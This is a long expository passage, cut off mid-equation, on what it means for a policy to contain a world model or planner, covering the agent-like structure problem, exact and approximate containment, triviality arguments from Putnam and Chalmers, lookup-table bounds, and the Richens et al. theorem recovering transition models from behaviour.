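# What it means for a policy to approximately contain a world model or a planner

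## What is claimed when a policy is said to contain a world model or a planner?

In control theory and artificial intelligence, a *policy* is any system that takes in observations and puts out actions, whatever goes on inside it. Thermostats, chess programs, wasps and people driving to work are all policies. Many researchers suspect that policies that reach their goals in a wide range of circumstances contain a *world model*, which represents the surroundings or predicts how they will change, and a *planner*, which uses the model to choose actions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea back to early psychology. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads, and Edward Tolman showed in 1948 that rats that have learned a maze can take shortcuts they have never walked.

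No one has proved the general claim, partly because it is unclear what "inside" means. An animal's brain or a trained neural network resembles the textbook picture of a model plus a planner at most roughly. Researchers disagree about what *containment* requires, that is, what it takes for either part to be present in such a system, exactly or approximately.

### Policy, environment, world model, planner

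A courier who delivers parcels by bicycle is an example of a policy. Her *environment* is the part of the world she observes and acts on: the streets, the traffic, the bridges over the river, and her own position. At each moment the environment is in some *state* (she is at the church, the north bridge is shut), and she changes it by turning left or right. She never sees the whole state. At the church her *observation* covers only one junction, so she must remember from the morning whether the bridge is open, or guess from the queue of cars.

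Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this loop in symbols. For a fixed environment, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and p(oₜ | sₜ) is the probability of each observation given the state. The policy π(aₜ | hₜ, g) is the probability of taking action aₜ given a task g and the history hₜ of observations and actions so far. This definition does not refer to the policy's *internals*, meaning its memory states or, in a neural network, its activations.

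"World model" has two senses. It can mean a representation of the present state, such as the courier's belief that she is at the church and that the north bridge is shut. It can also mean a predictor of how the state changes, such as her expectation that a left turn at the church will bring her to the river. A predictor that supplies p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is a *transition model*. A person can have either kind of world model without the other. A visitor whose phone shows her as a dot on a blank screen knows where she is but not where any street leads. A local who knows every street can still be lost if she gets off the bus at the wrong stop in fog.

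Authors often conflate the two senses. Zhu finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of all kinds, and notes that one can even regard an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the label covers predictors, representations and causal models, each of which commits its user to something different. They add that work on general agents still mostly takes a world model to be a transition model. By contrast, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes both senses in its definition, requiring a belief about the hidden state and a prediction of how actions will change it. A theorem that yields only a transition model therefore does not meet that definition, and the claim that "the policy contains a world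 model" is incomplete unless the writer specifies which sense they mean.

A planner takes a goal and returns actions expected to achieve it, usually by consulting a world model. The courier reads an address, compares a few routes in her head and sets off on one. A system whose beliefs, goal and planner are all separate parts is an *idealized agent*, the standard of comparison in most of this work. *Agent*, by the research group Dovetail, lists five parts: a boundary with the environment, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism that chooses actions by consulting the values and the model. Dovetail does not expect real systems to keep these parts neatly separate. A world model may be mixed up with the planning, or the boundary may be fuzzy. The group proposes to define the ideal first and then count as an agent anything within some distance of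 it, which requires a way to measure that distance.

### Behaviour and structure

Suppose a second courier has no map in her head. She carries a box with one card for every sequence of things she might see on her rounds, and each card shows the turn the first courier would make next, so the two always make the same turns. The second courier's policy is a *lookup table*, which stores one action for every possible observation history and computes nothing.

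The couriers have the same behaviour but different structure. *Behavior versus structure*, another Dovetail page, defines behaviour as actions regarded as a function of observations. A mathematical function is only a set of input-output pairs, and it doesn't specify how the outputs are produced. For example, x + x and 2x give the same function by different operations, and quicksort and bubble sort put every list into the same order by different steps. Infinitely many algorithms compute the same function, each with its own length and running time, so the function itself has neither, though it may have a shortest or a fastest algorithm.

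Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine a policy's internal structure without assumptions about which structures are possible or likely. A reader of *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this with a box that has a red button on top and a wire coming out of the side. Pressing the button puts a current through the wire. The box may hold a simple switch, or it may hold a radio that signals a nearby receiver, where a second circuit does some computations and then signals the box to close the circuit. The reply was that an observer can measure more than the current, such as the delay before it starts, which may be longer with the radio. Knowing a program's size and running time and testing it in many environments also leaves fewer candidates. That is a fair answer, but it relies on facts beyond the function from observations to actions.

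A policy can also contain more than its behaviour shows. In a grid world, a simple maze of squares, an agent may miss the goal square because it acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of the maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore extracted a map of the grid from a language model's activations and judged the model's moves against both that map and the real grid.

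Dovetail cares about structure because it affects generalization. A system that acts like an agent on the inputs tested so far may do something else on the next one, whereas a system with an agent's structure will keep acting like one. If the council digs up a street, the courier with the map can cope, but the courier with the cards needs a card written for that case. However, a planner with a badly wrong map will keep planning but fail to reach its destination.

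### The conjecture and its history

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, asked on LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant noted that neither term had a definition and proposed asking instead whether they could be defined in a way that made the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea. Garrabrant mostly expected that they could not, but thought that trying would help show what the terms ought to mean.

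The claim that agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture is trivially true if "agent-like behaviour" means behaviour that only such an architecture can produce. It is nearly trivial if the architecture is defined loosely. Suppose a world model may be anything that carries information about the environment, and search may be any process that yields information about outcomes. Then some model and some search lie behind every reliable success, because nothing hits a narrow target reliably without information about it. One reply gave the example of the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp seems to plan nothing, but evolution "searched" among its ancestors for a routine that worked. Garrabrant was willing to count evolution as an agent, but the implication then holds for the wasp together with its ancestry, and can't be used to infer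 what is inside the wasp.

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), by John Wentworth, states the conjecture more precisely. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof or a disproof, and Wentworth wrote the paper to explain what would deserve such a prize. Suppose a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, as when a parcel that could end up anywhere in town ends up at one door. The conjecture is that such a system very probably has an internal world model and an internal search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan. The probability should approach 1 as the system's size, its optimization power or some similar quantity grows. The world model should also be a distinct subsystem that takes in observations and answers queries from the search, though Wentworth leaves open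 what the queries look like.

Wentworth added the word "robustly" after a reader noticed that it was missing. The word matters because things without a planner can also steer the world. A virus released into a large population steers people towards coughing, and a program that exploits an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system could take over thousands of machines. Readers of the post answered that the steering stops once immune systems adapt and engineers patch the flaw, whereas a system with a model and a planner could look for another flaw. They were less sure about natural selection, which keeps succeeding but has a world model only in a strained sense.

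Wentworth also gives no credit for showing only that a system behaves as if it had the right parts. This rules out the coherence theorems, under which anyone who avoids certain losing bets acts as if maximizing expected utility. It also rules out the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly shows that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) notes that the theorem shows only that such a controller acts deterministically. The environment must also have hidden state and may have too many states to list. A proof needs only one framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to cover all of them. The conjecture is therefore hard to refute, because a defender can often answer a counterexample by changing the premise.

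Dovetail's *Agent* gives a version of the informal argument for this claim. Actions that improve the outcome in one environment worsen it in another. A policy that improves the outcome in every environment must therefore use its observations to identify which one it is in and act accordingly, so it must have some kind of model.

Everything before the last step is sound, and the courier with the cards satisfies it. A toy case in *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* shows how little "some kind of model" may amount to. A counter starts at some number, and one button moves it up and another moves it down, but which button does which varies from run to run. A policy of modest size that always brings the counter to the same value has to remember which button goes up. With that one bit, it can react to the number on display and needs no plan.

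### What a proof or a disproof would offer

A proof would let us draw conclusions about a system's internal structure from tests of its behaviour. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* explains how this could help AI safety. Developers already train machine-learning systems to a measured level of performance, and a theorem could turn that measurement into a lower bound on how agent-like the system is. The bound would matter if, as Dovetail thinks, agents are more dangerous than other systems. A disproof would also be useful, since it would mean that a system can be reliable across many environments without being an agent internally, and engineers could try to build such systems.

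Some people already see language models as a counterexample. The post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) argues that the models of early 2026 show "capable behavior without apparent agent structure", and that they do so by storing an enormous collection of short computations and combining them as needed. The evidence is an impression that models working on hard problems try one strategy after another and learn little from the details of a failure. The author concedes that long written chains of reasoning complicate this explanation, since they let a model compute in many successive steps. One commenter replied that many shallow pieces can together form something quite different in kind. Neither side can settle the question because there is no agreed test for agent structure.

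Mathematicians have only partly answered whether a capable policy must contain a world model. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the classical results show a policy *can* act optimally by using a world model, but leave open whether it must. Richens and colleagues, and later Nayebi, have since proved that good performance on suitable families of tasks implies some kinds of world model.

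### Altair's skeleton for a theorem

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) is the fullest attempt to lay out what a general theorem would need. Altair says that the result is not yet a conjecture, because most of its objects have a type but no definition.

The setting has two halves that take turns. The environment has a state s from a set S, and the policy has a memory state m from a set M. Observations and actions are single bits, 0 or 1. In each round the environment emits obs(s), the policy uses that bit to update its memory by a rule Φ_π, and the new memory determines the action through a function act. The environment then updates its own state by a rule Φ_env. One full round is

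s_next = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s)))).

Unlike Zhu's π, this description includes the policy's internals. Two policies can agree on every action and still differ in M and Φ_π, so the word "structure" can refer to something beyond the actions. Altair places five objects around this loop.

| Part | Symbol | Meaning | How far Altair pins it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment class | ENV | the environments in which policies run | diverse; all share the state set S |
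| Policy class | POL | the candidate policies | should include lookup tables, utility maximizers and something like trained networks |
| Performance measure | perf: POL × ℕ → ℝ | how well a policy has done by time t across all of ENV | better outcomes everywhere give a higher number; otherwise open |
| Length cap | len(π) ≤ n | a limit on the length of the policy's description | n must leave room for at least one real agent |
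| Degree of agent structure | struct: POL → [0, 1] | how agent-like the policy is inside | 1 for an ideal agent, perhaps 0 for a lookup table |

The environment class has to be diverse because a policy can do well in a narrow one by using a trick. If ENV contains only mazes without loops, the rule "keep to the left-hand wall" solves them all, and nobody would say it contains a world model. Altair suggests expected utility as the performance measure, with simpler environments weighted more heavily when the class is infinite.

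A theorem would then work like a sieve. Run every policy in every environment, and keep those that do well enough and are short enough:

POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }.

The length cap is meant to exclude lookup tables, whose descriptions grow exponentially with time. The hoped-for theorem would give a minimum value of struct for every remaining policy, and this minimum should approach 1 as the demands on the policies tighten. Altair also lists more modest targets, such as showing that policies that do better than average have at least some agent structure, or that policies that do well end up containing a model of their particular environment.

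All of these need a definition of struct, or of "containing", and Altair gives none. The literature offers several candidates, each corresponding to a different question about the courier. Could an outsider work out the map of the town from her deliveries alone? Does her memory distinguish every pair of situations that require different turns? Could a simple function, fitted to recordings of her brain, determine where she is? How many bits of information about the town does her brain hold? If someone altered only the part of her brain that represents the north bridge, would her route change as an idealized courier's would? The answers can conflict even for one policy. An outsider who can reconstruct the map from the first courier's turns can do so equally well from the turns of the courier with the cards.

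## Why does an exact definition of containment not work?

Mathematicians have a standard definition of what it means for one changing system to follow another, and it is the obvious one to try on the two couriers. It requires a map that assigns a world model state to every state of the policy's internals, and the map must still give the right model state as both systems change over time.

### Two routes round a square

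Let m be the policy's memory and z the state of the model. In each step something happens, which we can write as s: an observation arrives, an action goes out, or both. The policy updates its memory by a rule U, and the model updates its state by a rule V. The policy exactly contains the model if some map f satisfies

f(U(m, s)) = V(f(m), s) for every memory state m and every event s.

The memory and the model can be drawn as a square. The present memory is at the top left and the next memory is at the top right, with the present and next states of the model below them. The function f maps each memory to the model state beneath it. We can get from the top left corner to the bottom right by updating the memory and then applying f, or by applying f and then updating the model. The square *commutes* if both routes always end at the same model state.

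Suppose a button switches a lamp in another room on or off. The lamp starts off, and the policy counts its own presses, returning to 0 after 3. Let f map the counts 0 and 2 to "off" and the counts 1 and 3 to "on". At count 3, one more press takes the count to 0, which f maps to "off". Applying f first gives the same result, since f maps 3 to "on" and a press turns the lamp off. The two orders also agree at the other three counts, so the policy contains an exact model of the lamp, although it keeps more detail than the lamp has. A map that sends 0 and 1 to "off" and 2 and 3 to "on" fails at the first press. This is a world model in the sense that it represents the lamp's present state. The policy doesn't have to predict what a press would do before making it.

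Researchers use several versions of this square. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a version that leaves out time, for a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. One route goes from the living room through the camera and the network's early layers to its activations, and then through a map g to a position on a floor plan. The other goes directly from the room to that position. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a square for beliefs. Their map interprets each internal state as a set of environment states that the system considers possible. After each action and sensor reading, the new set must include every state that is possible given the old set and the reading. It may include more, because they allow a system to forget.

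### One wrong step refutes it

Suppose the lamp policy counts presses up to 1,000 and then starts again at 0, so its memory has 1,001 states. If f sends even counts to "off" and odd counts to "on", 1,000 of the 1,001 steps are right. The step from 1,000 back to 0 is wrong, because both counts are even but the lamp has changed. No other map is right on every step, because 1,001 presses return the memory to where it began but leave the lamp in the opposite state. Under the exact definition, then, neither this policy nor one that ignores the button contains a model of the lamp.

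A trained network or a brain will always have some such flaw. Li and colleagues define containment with equations but say in an appendix that readers should take these as approximations, since few networks compute their task perfectly. They leave it to context how much error is allowed. They accept a readout that is far from accurate but much better than chance as evidence that a network does more than memorize surface statistics. Such a network may still act partly on other things. For example, one trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

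An exact definition also implies that a system can never misrepresent the world. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a network that sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. If a network does this but treats one particular unequal pair as equal, then intuitively it misrepresents that pair. But an exact definition matches the network to a different algorithm that includes the exception, and the network follows that algorithm correctly. The lamp policy likewise contains a perfect model of an odd lamp that fails to respond to every 1,001st press. Geiger and colleagues see the impossibility of error as a problem because many philosophers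 hold that nothing represents unless it can also misrepresent. They suggest preferring the simpler algorithm where it predicts better, or where the larger system treats the deviation as an error to correct, and either choice gives up exactness.

### A free choice of map lets everything in

The definition is also too weak because it puts no limit on f. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. He was arguing against the idea that having a mind consists in running the right program.

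Light and gravity from outside keep disturbing a rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can call its states in the seven successive minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 s₁ to s₇. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. If we define physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", and map a to A and b to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton, because the rock is in a new state at each moment and we can label each state however we like.

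A state like "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is hard to dismiss as unreal. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that anyone can draw the line between natural and unnatural states objectively. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that ordinary physics and engineering use such groupings all the time. For example, the electrical states of a personal computer are collections of different signals in different places.

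Chalmers objects instead that Putnam matched only the transitions that actually occurred. An implementation must also be such that if the system were in any state that maps to A, it would move to one that maps to B, however it had reached the first state. The rock might have behaved differently in slightly different light. And if the automaton has states C and D that never came up between 12:00 and 12:07, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

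Chalmers goes on to show that this isn't enough. Suppose a system has a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever one sets it. Each dial setting provides a new run of clock states, which one can assign to any parts of the automaton that are still unmatched. Any system with a clock and a dial, however simple, therefore implements every automaton that takes no inputs, and satisfies all the "would have" conditions.

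Unlike a clock, a policy responds to its inputs, but the same problem arises if the system keeps a log h of everything that has happened to it. Take any model, with any starting state z₀ and any update rule V, and let f(h) be the state the model reaches when it starts at z₀ and runs through the log. When an event s arrives, the log grows by one entry, and f of the longer log is V(f(h), s) by definition. The square therefore commutes for every log, including those that never occur. All the modelling happens in f, which the observer supplies. Under the exact definition, a bare log contains a map of the courier's town and, with a different f, a map of a town she has never visited.

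Chalmers accepts the result for simple automata, provided the system's outputs are also right. A machine that always prints 0, with a log and a dial attached, implements a machine that tests each number for primality and then prints 0 whether or not it is prime. A giant lookup table may implement every automaton that behaves the same way.

### How much of Chalmers's reply carries over

Chalmers's remedy is to require structured states. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, the state is a list of components, and the next value of each may depend on the present values of the others. An implementation must give each component its own physical region, and the transitions must be correct for every combination of component values. Keeping a separate log in each region no longer works. With three components, the first region's log contains its own past and the inputs, but not a change that someone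 may have just made to the second region. To account for such changes, each region must copy all the others at every step, so the system triples in size each time and after 100 steps is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

That excludes false implementations in practice, but Chalmers thinks a better account would also exclude them in principle. The paper suggests that a single uniform mechanism should lie behind each transition, but leaves the details open. Sprevak argues that the account still fails to block the triviality arguments, and that it does not cover every kind of computer, because translating a Turing machine into a list of components loses the distinction between the data on the tape and the part that controls the machine.

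The demand that a map also cover unrealized transitions carries over well to policies, because experimenters can set a network's activations to chosen values and watch what follows, which they cannot do with a rock. The demand matters because a map fitted to recordings of a network has matched only a *trace*, the states that the network passed through in one run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program.

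A definition that requires each variable to have its own neurons works badly for neural networks, which tend to spread one variable over many neurons and to use one neuron for many variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the puzzle about pairs in which no grouping of neurons revealed the natural algorithm, so such a definition would miss it. The algorithm appeared once the researchers rotated the coordinates of a layer, so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons.

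If we then let f mix the internals in any way, the definition becomes empty again. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any neural network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it, even when experimenters swap internal values from one run into another. The conditions are mild. The main one is that different inputs stay different in every layer, so the network keeps a full record of its input. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet this condition before any training. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps perfectly matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for working out who received a gift in a sentence, although the models could not do this task. The proof shows only that a map exists, and the map may be so complicated that it fails on new inputs.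 Even so, a usable definition must limit f somehow, whether f is a decoder that reads the internals or an alignment map that also guides interventions, and the choice of limit is contentious in both cases.

Counting only systems that succeed does not help either. Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever a system keeps itself and its surroundings within some desired set of conditions, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently. The theorem needs no further assumptions, so it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has one state, so the observer gives it one unchanging belief, "the door is in one of the acceptable positions", which remains true. They contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They accept that a model may be more or less trivial but do not offer a measure of triviality. They also hold that the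 interpretation belongs as much to the observer as to the system, which makes the theorem a poor guide to what a policy contains.

### Four policies and four rooms

A small example shows what a better definition would have to distinguish. A robot stands in a hall, and its goal is in one of four rooms. Two lamps in the hall show which one. The first lamp shows a bit X₁, which indicates whether the room is in the left or right wing, and the second shows a bit X₂, which indicates whether it is at the front or back. The bits are independent fair coin flips, so each room has probability 1/4. The robot sees the lamps and commits to one of four routes.

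Policies A, B, C and D all control such a robot. One of them uses XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they agree.

| Policy | What it stores | How it chooses a route | Map from the store to (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X₁ and X₂ | finds the room on a floor plan and works out a route | read the two bits as they stand |
| B | X₁ and (X₁ XOR X₂) | applies XOR to the two stored bits to recover X₂, then does as A does | keep the first bit, and XOR the two to get the second |
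| C | X₁ and X₂ | a separate connection runs from the lamps to the motors, and nothing reads the stored bits | read the two bits as they stand |
| D | a table with four rows | finds the row for the lamps it sees and takes the route listed there | translate the number of the chosen row |

All four reach the goal every time. No test of success on this task can tell them apart, however often one repeats it.

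The exact definition does no better. If f can be any map, all four policies contain a representation of where the goal is, because each has a map from its internals to the right room, provided the row that D selects counts as part of its internals. If f can only read stored bits as they are, the definition excludes B, even though B does just what A does after one XOR. It still includes C, even though C's robot would take the same route if someone erased the stored bits.

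B and C are both plausible. For B, Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit for the puzzle about pairs that stores the result for the first pair and the final answer, but not the result for the second pair, which can be recovered by combining the other two. They treat it as a hard case for their account of what it takes to implement an algorithm. For C, Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations have two parts, where one contains a world model and the later layers read only the other. They think this could easily happen in practice, because a large network holds so much information that some simple map will probably find some feature of the world in it, whether or not the network uses that feature.

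### Lookup tables and the cap on length

D has only four rows, but a table needs a row for every history, and T binary observations can form 2ᵀ histories. A table covering 20 observations needs about a million rows, and one covering 300 needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The length cap that Altair proposes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* can therefore exclude tables that cover long histories. A program that computes its actions has the same length however long it runs.

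Alfred Harwood, who worked on the problem with Altair, calculated how small a table can be in the LessWrong post *Ruling out lookup tables* (2025). The table may use the most efficient code available, as long as it still holds an entry for each input and each output. Let it have m entries in all, with the i-th distinct entry appearing nᵢ times. The best code gives that entry log₂(m/nᵢ) bits, so common entries get short codes, and the whole table takes at least

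L_min = Σᵢ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) bits.

A program that answers every tested input correctly can't be a table if it is shorter than a table of those inputs and outputs would have to be. Harwood's example is a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. A million bits can hold about 63,000 distinct entries, or 31,500 inputs with their outputs, so if the program correctly answers more inputs than that, it is not a table. For a program of a trillion bits, about the size of a neural network with 60 billion weights, the limit is about 14 billion inputs.

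A program that satisfies the bound may still, as Harwood notes, compute some other function that agrees with the expected one on the tested inputs. It may also be part table and part calculation. For example, a program can square the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and looking up its square in a list of ten. Harwood counts this as computing the function, since finding the last digit captures something real about it. One commenter replied that nearly all real programs are such mixtures, and that the algorithm a program uses matters more than whether it is a table. Excluding tables from every part of a program would need a different bound, based on the number of distinct outputs, and a policy that chooses between left and right has only two.

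Altair also considers requiring policies to keep succeeding as the range of environments grows, because a finite table will eventually lack a row it needs. This requirement also rules out tables but doesn't determine what the remaining policies contain. For instance, the left-hand-wall rule for mazes satisfies any reasonable cap.

In the four rooms, any cap low enough to exclude D also excludes A, because D's table has only four short rows while A needs a floor plan and a procedure for finding routes. The table becomes the longer description only in larger buildings with longer histories. There the cap would remove D, but B and C would pass almost any cap that A passes, because they differ from A by only a few instructions.

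## Does a policy contain a world model that can be worked out from its behaviour?

An outsider who saw only the first courier's turns might still be able to draw a map of the town. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, proves a version of this idea. If a policy does well enough on a rich enough family of goals, its choices alone determine its environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. The proof uses only the policy's behaviour, so it needs no map from internals to model states and avoids the trouble with unrestricted maps. For the same reason, it doesn't show where in the policy the model is. Researchers disagree about whether the result shows containment at all.

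### The environment, the goals and the standard of success

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a and never changes. For any two states, some sequence of actions leads from the first to the second. The policy sees the exact state at every step.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Each sub-goal names some states or actions and a time (now, at the next step, or eventually). The *depth* of a sequence is its number of sub-goals, so "reach the baker's eventually, then hand over the parcel at once, then reach the depot eventually" has depth three. The depth of a choice, such as that sequence *or* "leave the parcel at the post office eventually", is the depth of its longest option.

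The policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action, with no randomness. It need not be perfect. Its regret is at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

chance that the policy succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible policy succeeds.

With δ = 0.1, for example, a policy must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best policy reaches 50% of the time. The theorem doesn't depend on how the policy was built or trained, or on whether its preferences are consistent.

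A world model here means a transition model, which is a set of estimates P̂(s′ | s, a) that differ from the true probabilities by at most some ε. The policy doesn't need a model of the current state because it observes that state directly.

### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose the courier's town has a drawbridge. Whenever she stands at its foot and rides forward, she gets across with probability 0.3, and otherwise the keeper turns her back. An examiner who does not know this number wants to learn it from her choices. The examiner picks a number k between 0 and 100 and lets her choose between two options:

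- ride forward now, and then get across at most k times in 100 tries; or
- ring your bell now, and then get across more than k times in 100 tries.

Her first move does not affect the tries and only shows which option she has chosen, since she cannot ride and ring at once. She has to return to the foot of the bridge for each try, which she can always do because every place is reachable and there is no deadline. Her skill cannot change the odds of a single try, so the number of crossings X follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. At best, she succeeds with probability P(X ≤ k) if she rides first and P(X > k) if she rings first.

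| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Best opening move | Moves open to her if δ = 0.1 | Moves open to her if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.296 | 0.704 | ring | ring | ring |
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 | ring | ring | either |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | ring | ring | either |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | ride | ride | either |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 | ride | ride | either |
| 32 | 0.711 | 0.289 | ride | ride | ride |

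An optimal courier rings for every k up to 29 and rides from 30 onwards. The switch comes at the median of the distribution, which is always within one of the mean, here 100 × 0.3 = 30. The examiner divides the switching point by the number of tries and gets 0.30. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half, which gives 0.295.) The examiner needs to see only one opening move for each value of k, not the tries themselves.

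A courier who is not optimal may switch too early or too late, but her regret limits by how much. If she rides, P(X ≤ k) must be at least (1 − δ) times P(X > k), and if she rings, P(X > k) must be at least (1 − δ) times P(X ≤ k). With δ = 0.1, she must still switch at exactly 30. With δ = 0.5, she can switch anywhere from 28 to 32, so the estimate is off by at most 0.02.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model. Richens and colleagues compare this with planning, which works out a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a model. Their algorithm works out a model from a policy and its goals, but it needs a great many goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) put the number at the goal depth times the square of the number of states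 times the number of actions, which is 200,000 goals for 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 100.

### How accurate the recovered model is

For any δ below 1 and any depth n above 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability of the transition. Each try uses up two sub-goals, one for returning to the state and one for the outcome, and the opening move uses one more. A hundred tries therefore need a depth of 201, and a depth of 101 allows 50 tries. For the drawbridge with 100 tries and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.048. It is a loose bound, since such a courier has to switch at exactly 30. When δ is small and n is large, a sharper estimate applies, and the error shrinks like δ/√n plus 1/n.

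At n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 for a transition with P = 0.5 and about 0.015 for one with P = 0.01. The second bound is larger than P itself, so it allows an estimate of zero, which is what the procedure gives. An event with probability 0.01 has a 60.5% chance of never occurring in 50 tries, so an optimal courier bets on "at most k" even at k = 0, just as she would if the event were impossible. A policy can therefore be optimal on these goals without taking the rare transition into account. For P = 0.01, the bound falls to about 0.005 at n = 1,001. The procedure gives exact probabilities for transitions that always or never happen.

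The bound also holds for policies that usually fail. With δ = 0.9, a depth of 2,001 still gives an error of at most 0.05 at P = 0.5. Richens and colleagues conclude that a policy must have learned an accurate model if it can reach long-horizon goals, even with a high failure rate. But such a policy is hard to find. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic policy is not optimal and looks only at the present state and the goal, no single δ below 1 covers it at every depth. Small shortfalls multiply, so a policy that reaches 99% of the best success rate on one sub-goal reaches only 37% of it on a hundred independent repetitions. For such a policy, one cannot make the error disappear by holding δ fixed and increasing the depth n.

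### Goals that end after one step

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. To find out whether this limit comes from the proof or from the policies themselves, Richens and colleagues studied *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. They proved that the behaviour of even an optimal myopic agent gives no information about the size of any transition probability.

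Suppose someone asks the courier to be on the far bank after her next move. She needs to know which move is most likely to get her there, but not whether its chance of success is 0.9 or 0.2. For requests like this, she can act optimally using only a list of the best action for each state and each set of target states. Any such list is also optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, because every choice is then equally good. The probability of a given transition in that environment can be anything from 0 to 1, so knowing the list does not narrow down its value.

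The theorem limits what an outsider can infer from an agent's behaviour, but we can conclude less from it about what the agent contains. A myopic agent might choose its moves by storing every transition probability exactly and comparing them. Its actions would reveal only which probabilities are largest, so recovery from behaviour could miss the perfect transition model it contains.

### An experiment with policies that sometimes fail completely

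Real policies do well on some goals and fail others altogether, so their regret over the whole family is δ = 1 and the bound is uninformative. Richens and colleagues tested whether the procedure works anyway. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering.

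They used a simpler algorithm with weaker guarantees. It first tests whether the agent's choices imply that a transition is more likely to succeed or to fail. It then has the agent choose between a fixed number of the more likely outcome in a row and a growing number of the other. The algorithm estimates the probability from the point at which the choice flips again. The table shows the average error of these estimates.

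| Goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed some goals completely, at every depth, yet the recovered models were fairly accurate for agents with enough experience. Richens and colleagues also measured each agent's competence by the greatest depth at which its average regret stayed within 0.04. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as the theorem's bound. Going from a depth of 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error, presumably because the remaining error came from the agent's own model, which was slightly wrong because its experience was limited.

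Each agent built its own model by estimating the transition probabilities from its experience, and planned with that model, although the algorithm was given only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from a policy that was built around one. It's weaker evidence about *model-free* agents, which are trained without a model.

Letcher and colleagues, who include Richens, took up that case, but they used more than behaviour. Their agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking a given action in a given state in pursuit of a given goal. Each Q-value is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

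Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g), summed over all s′,

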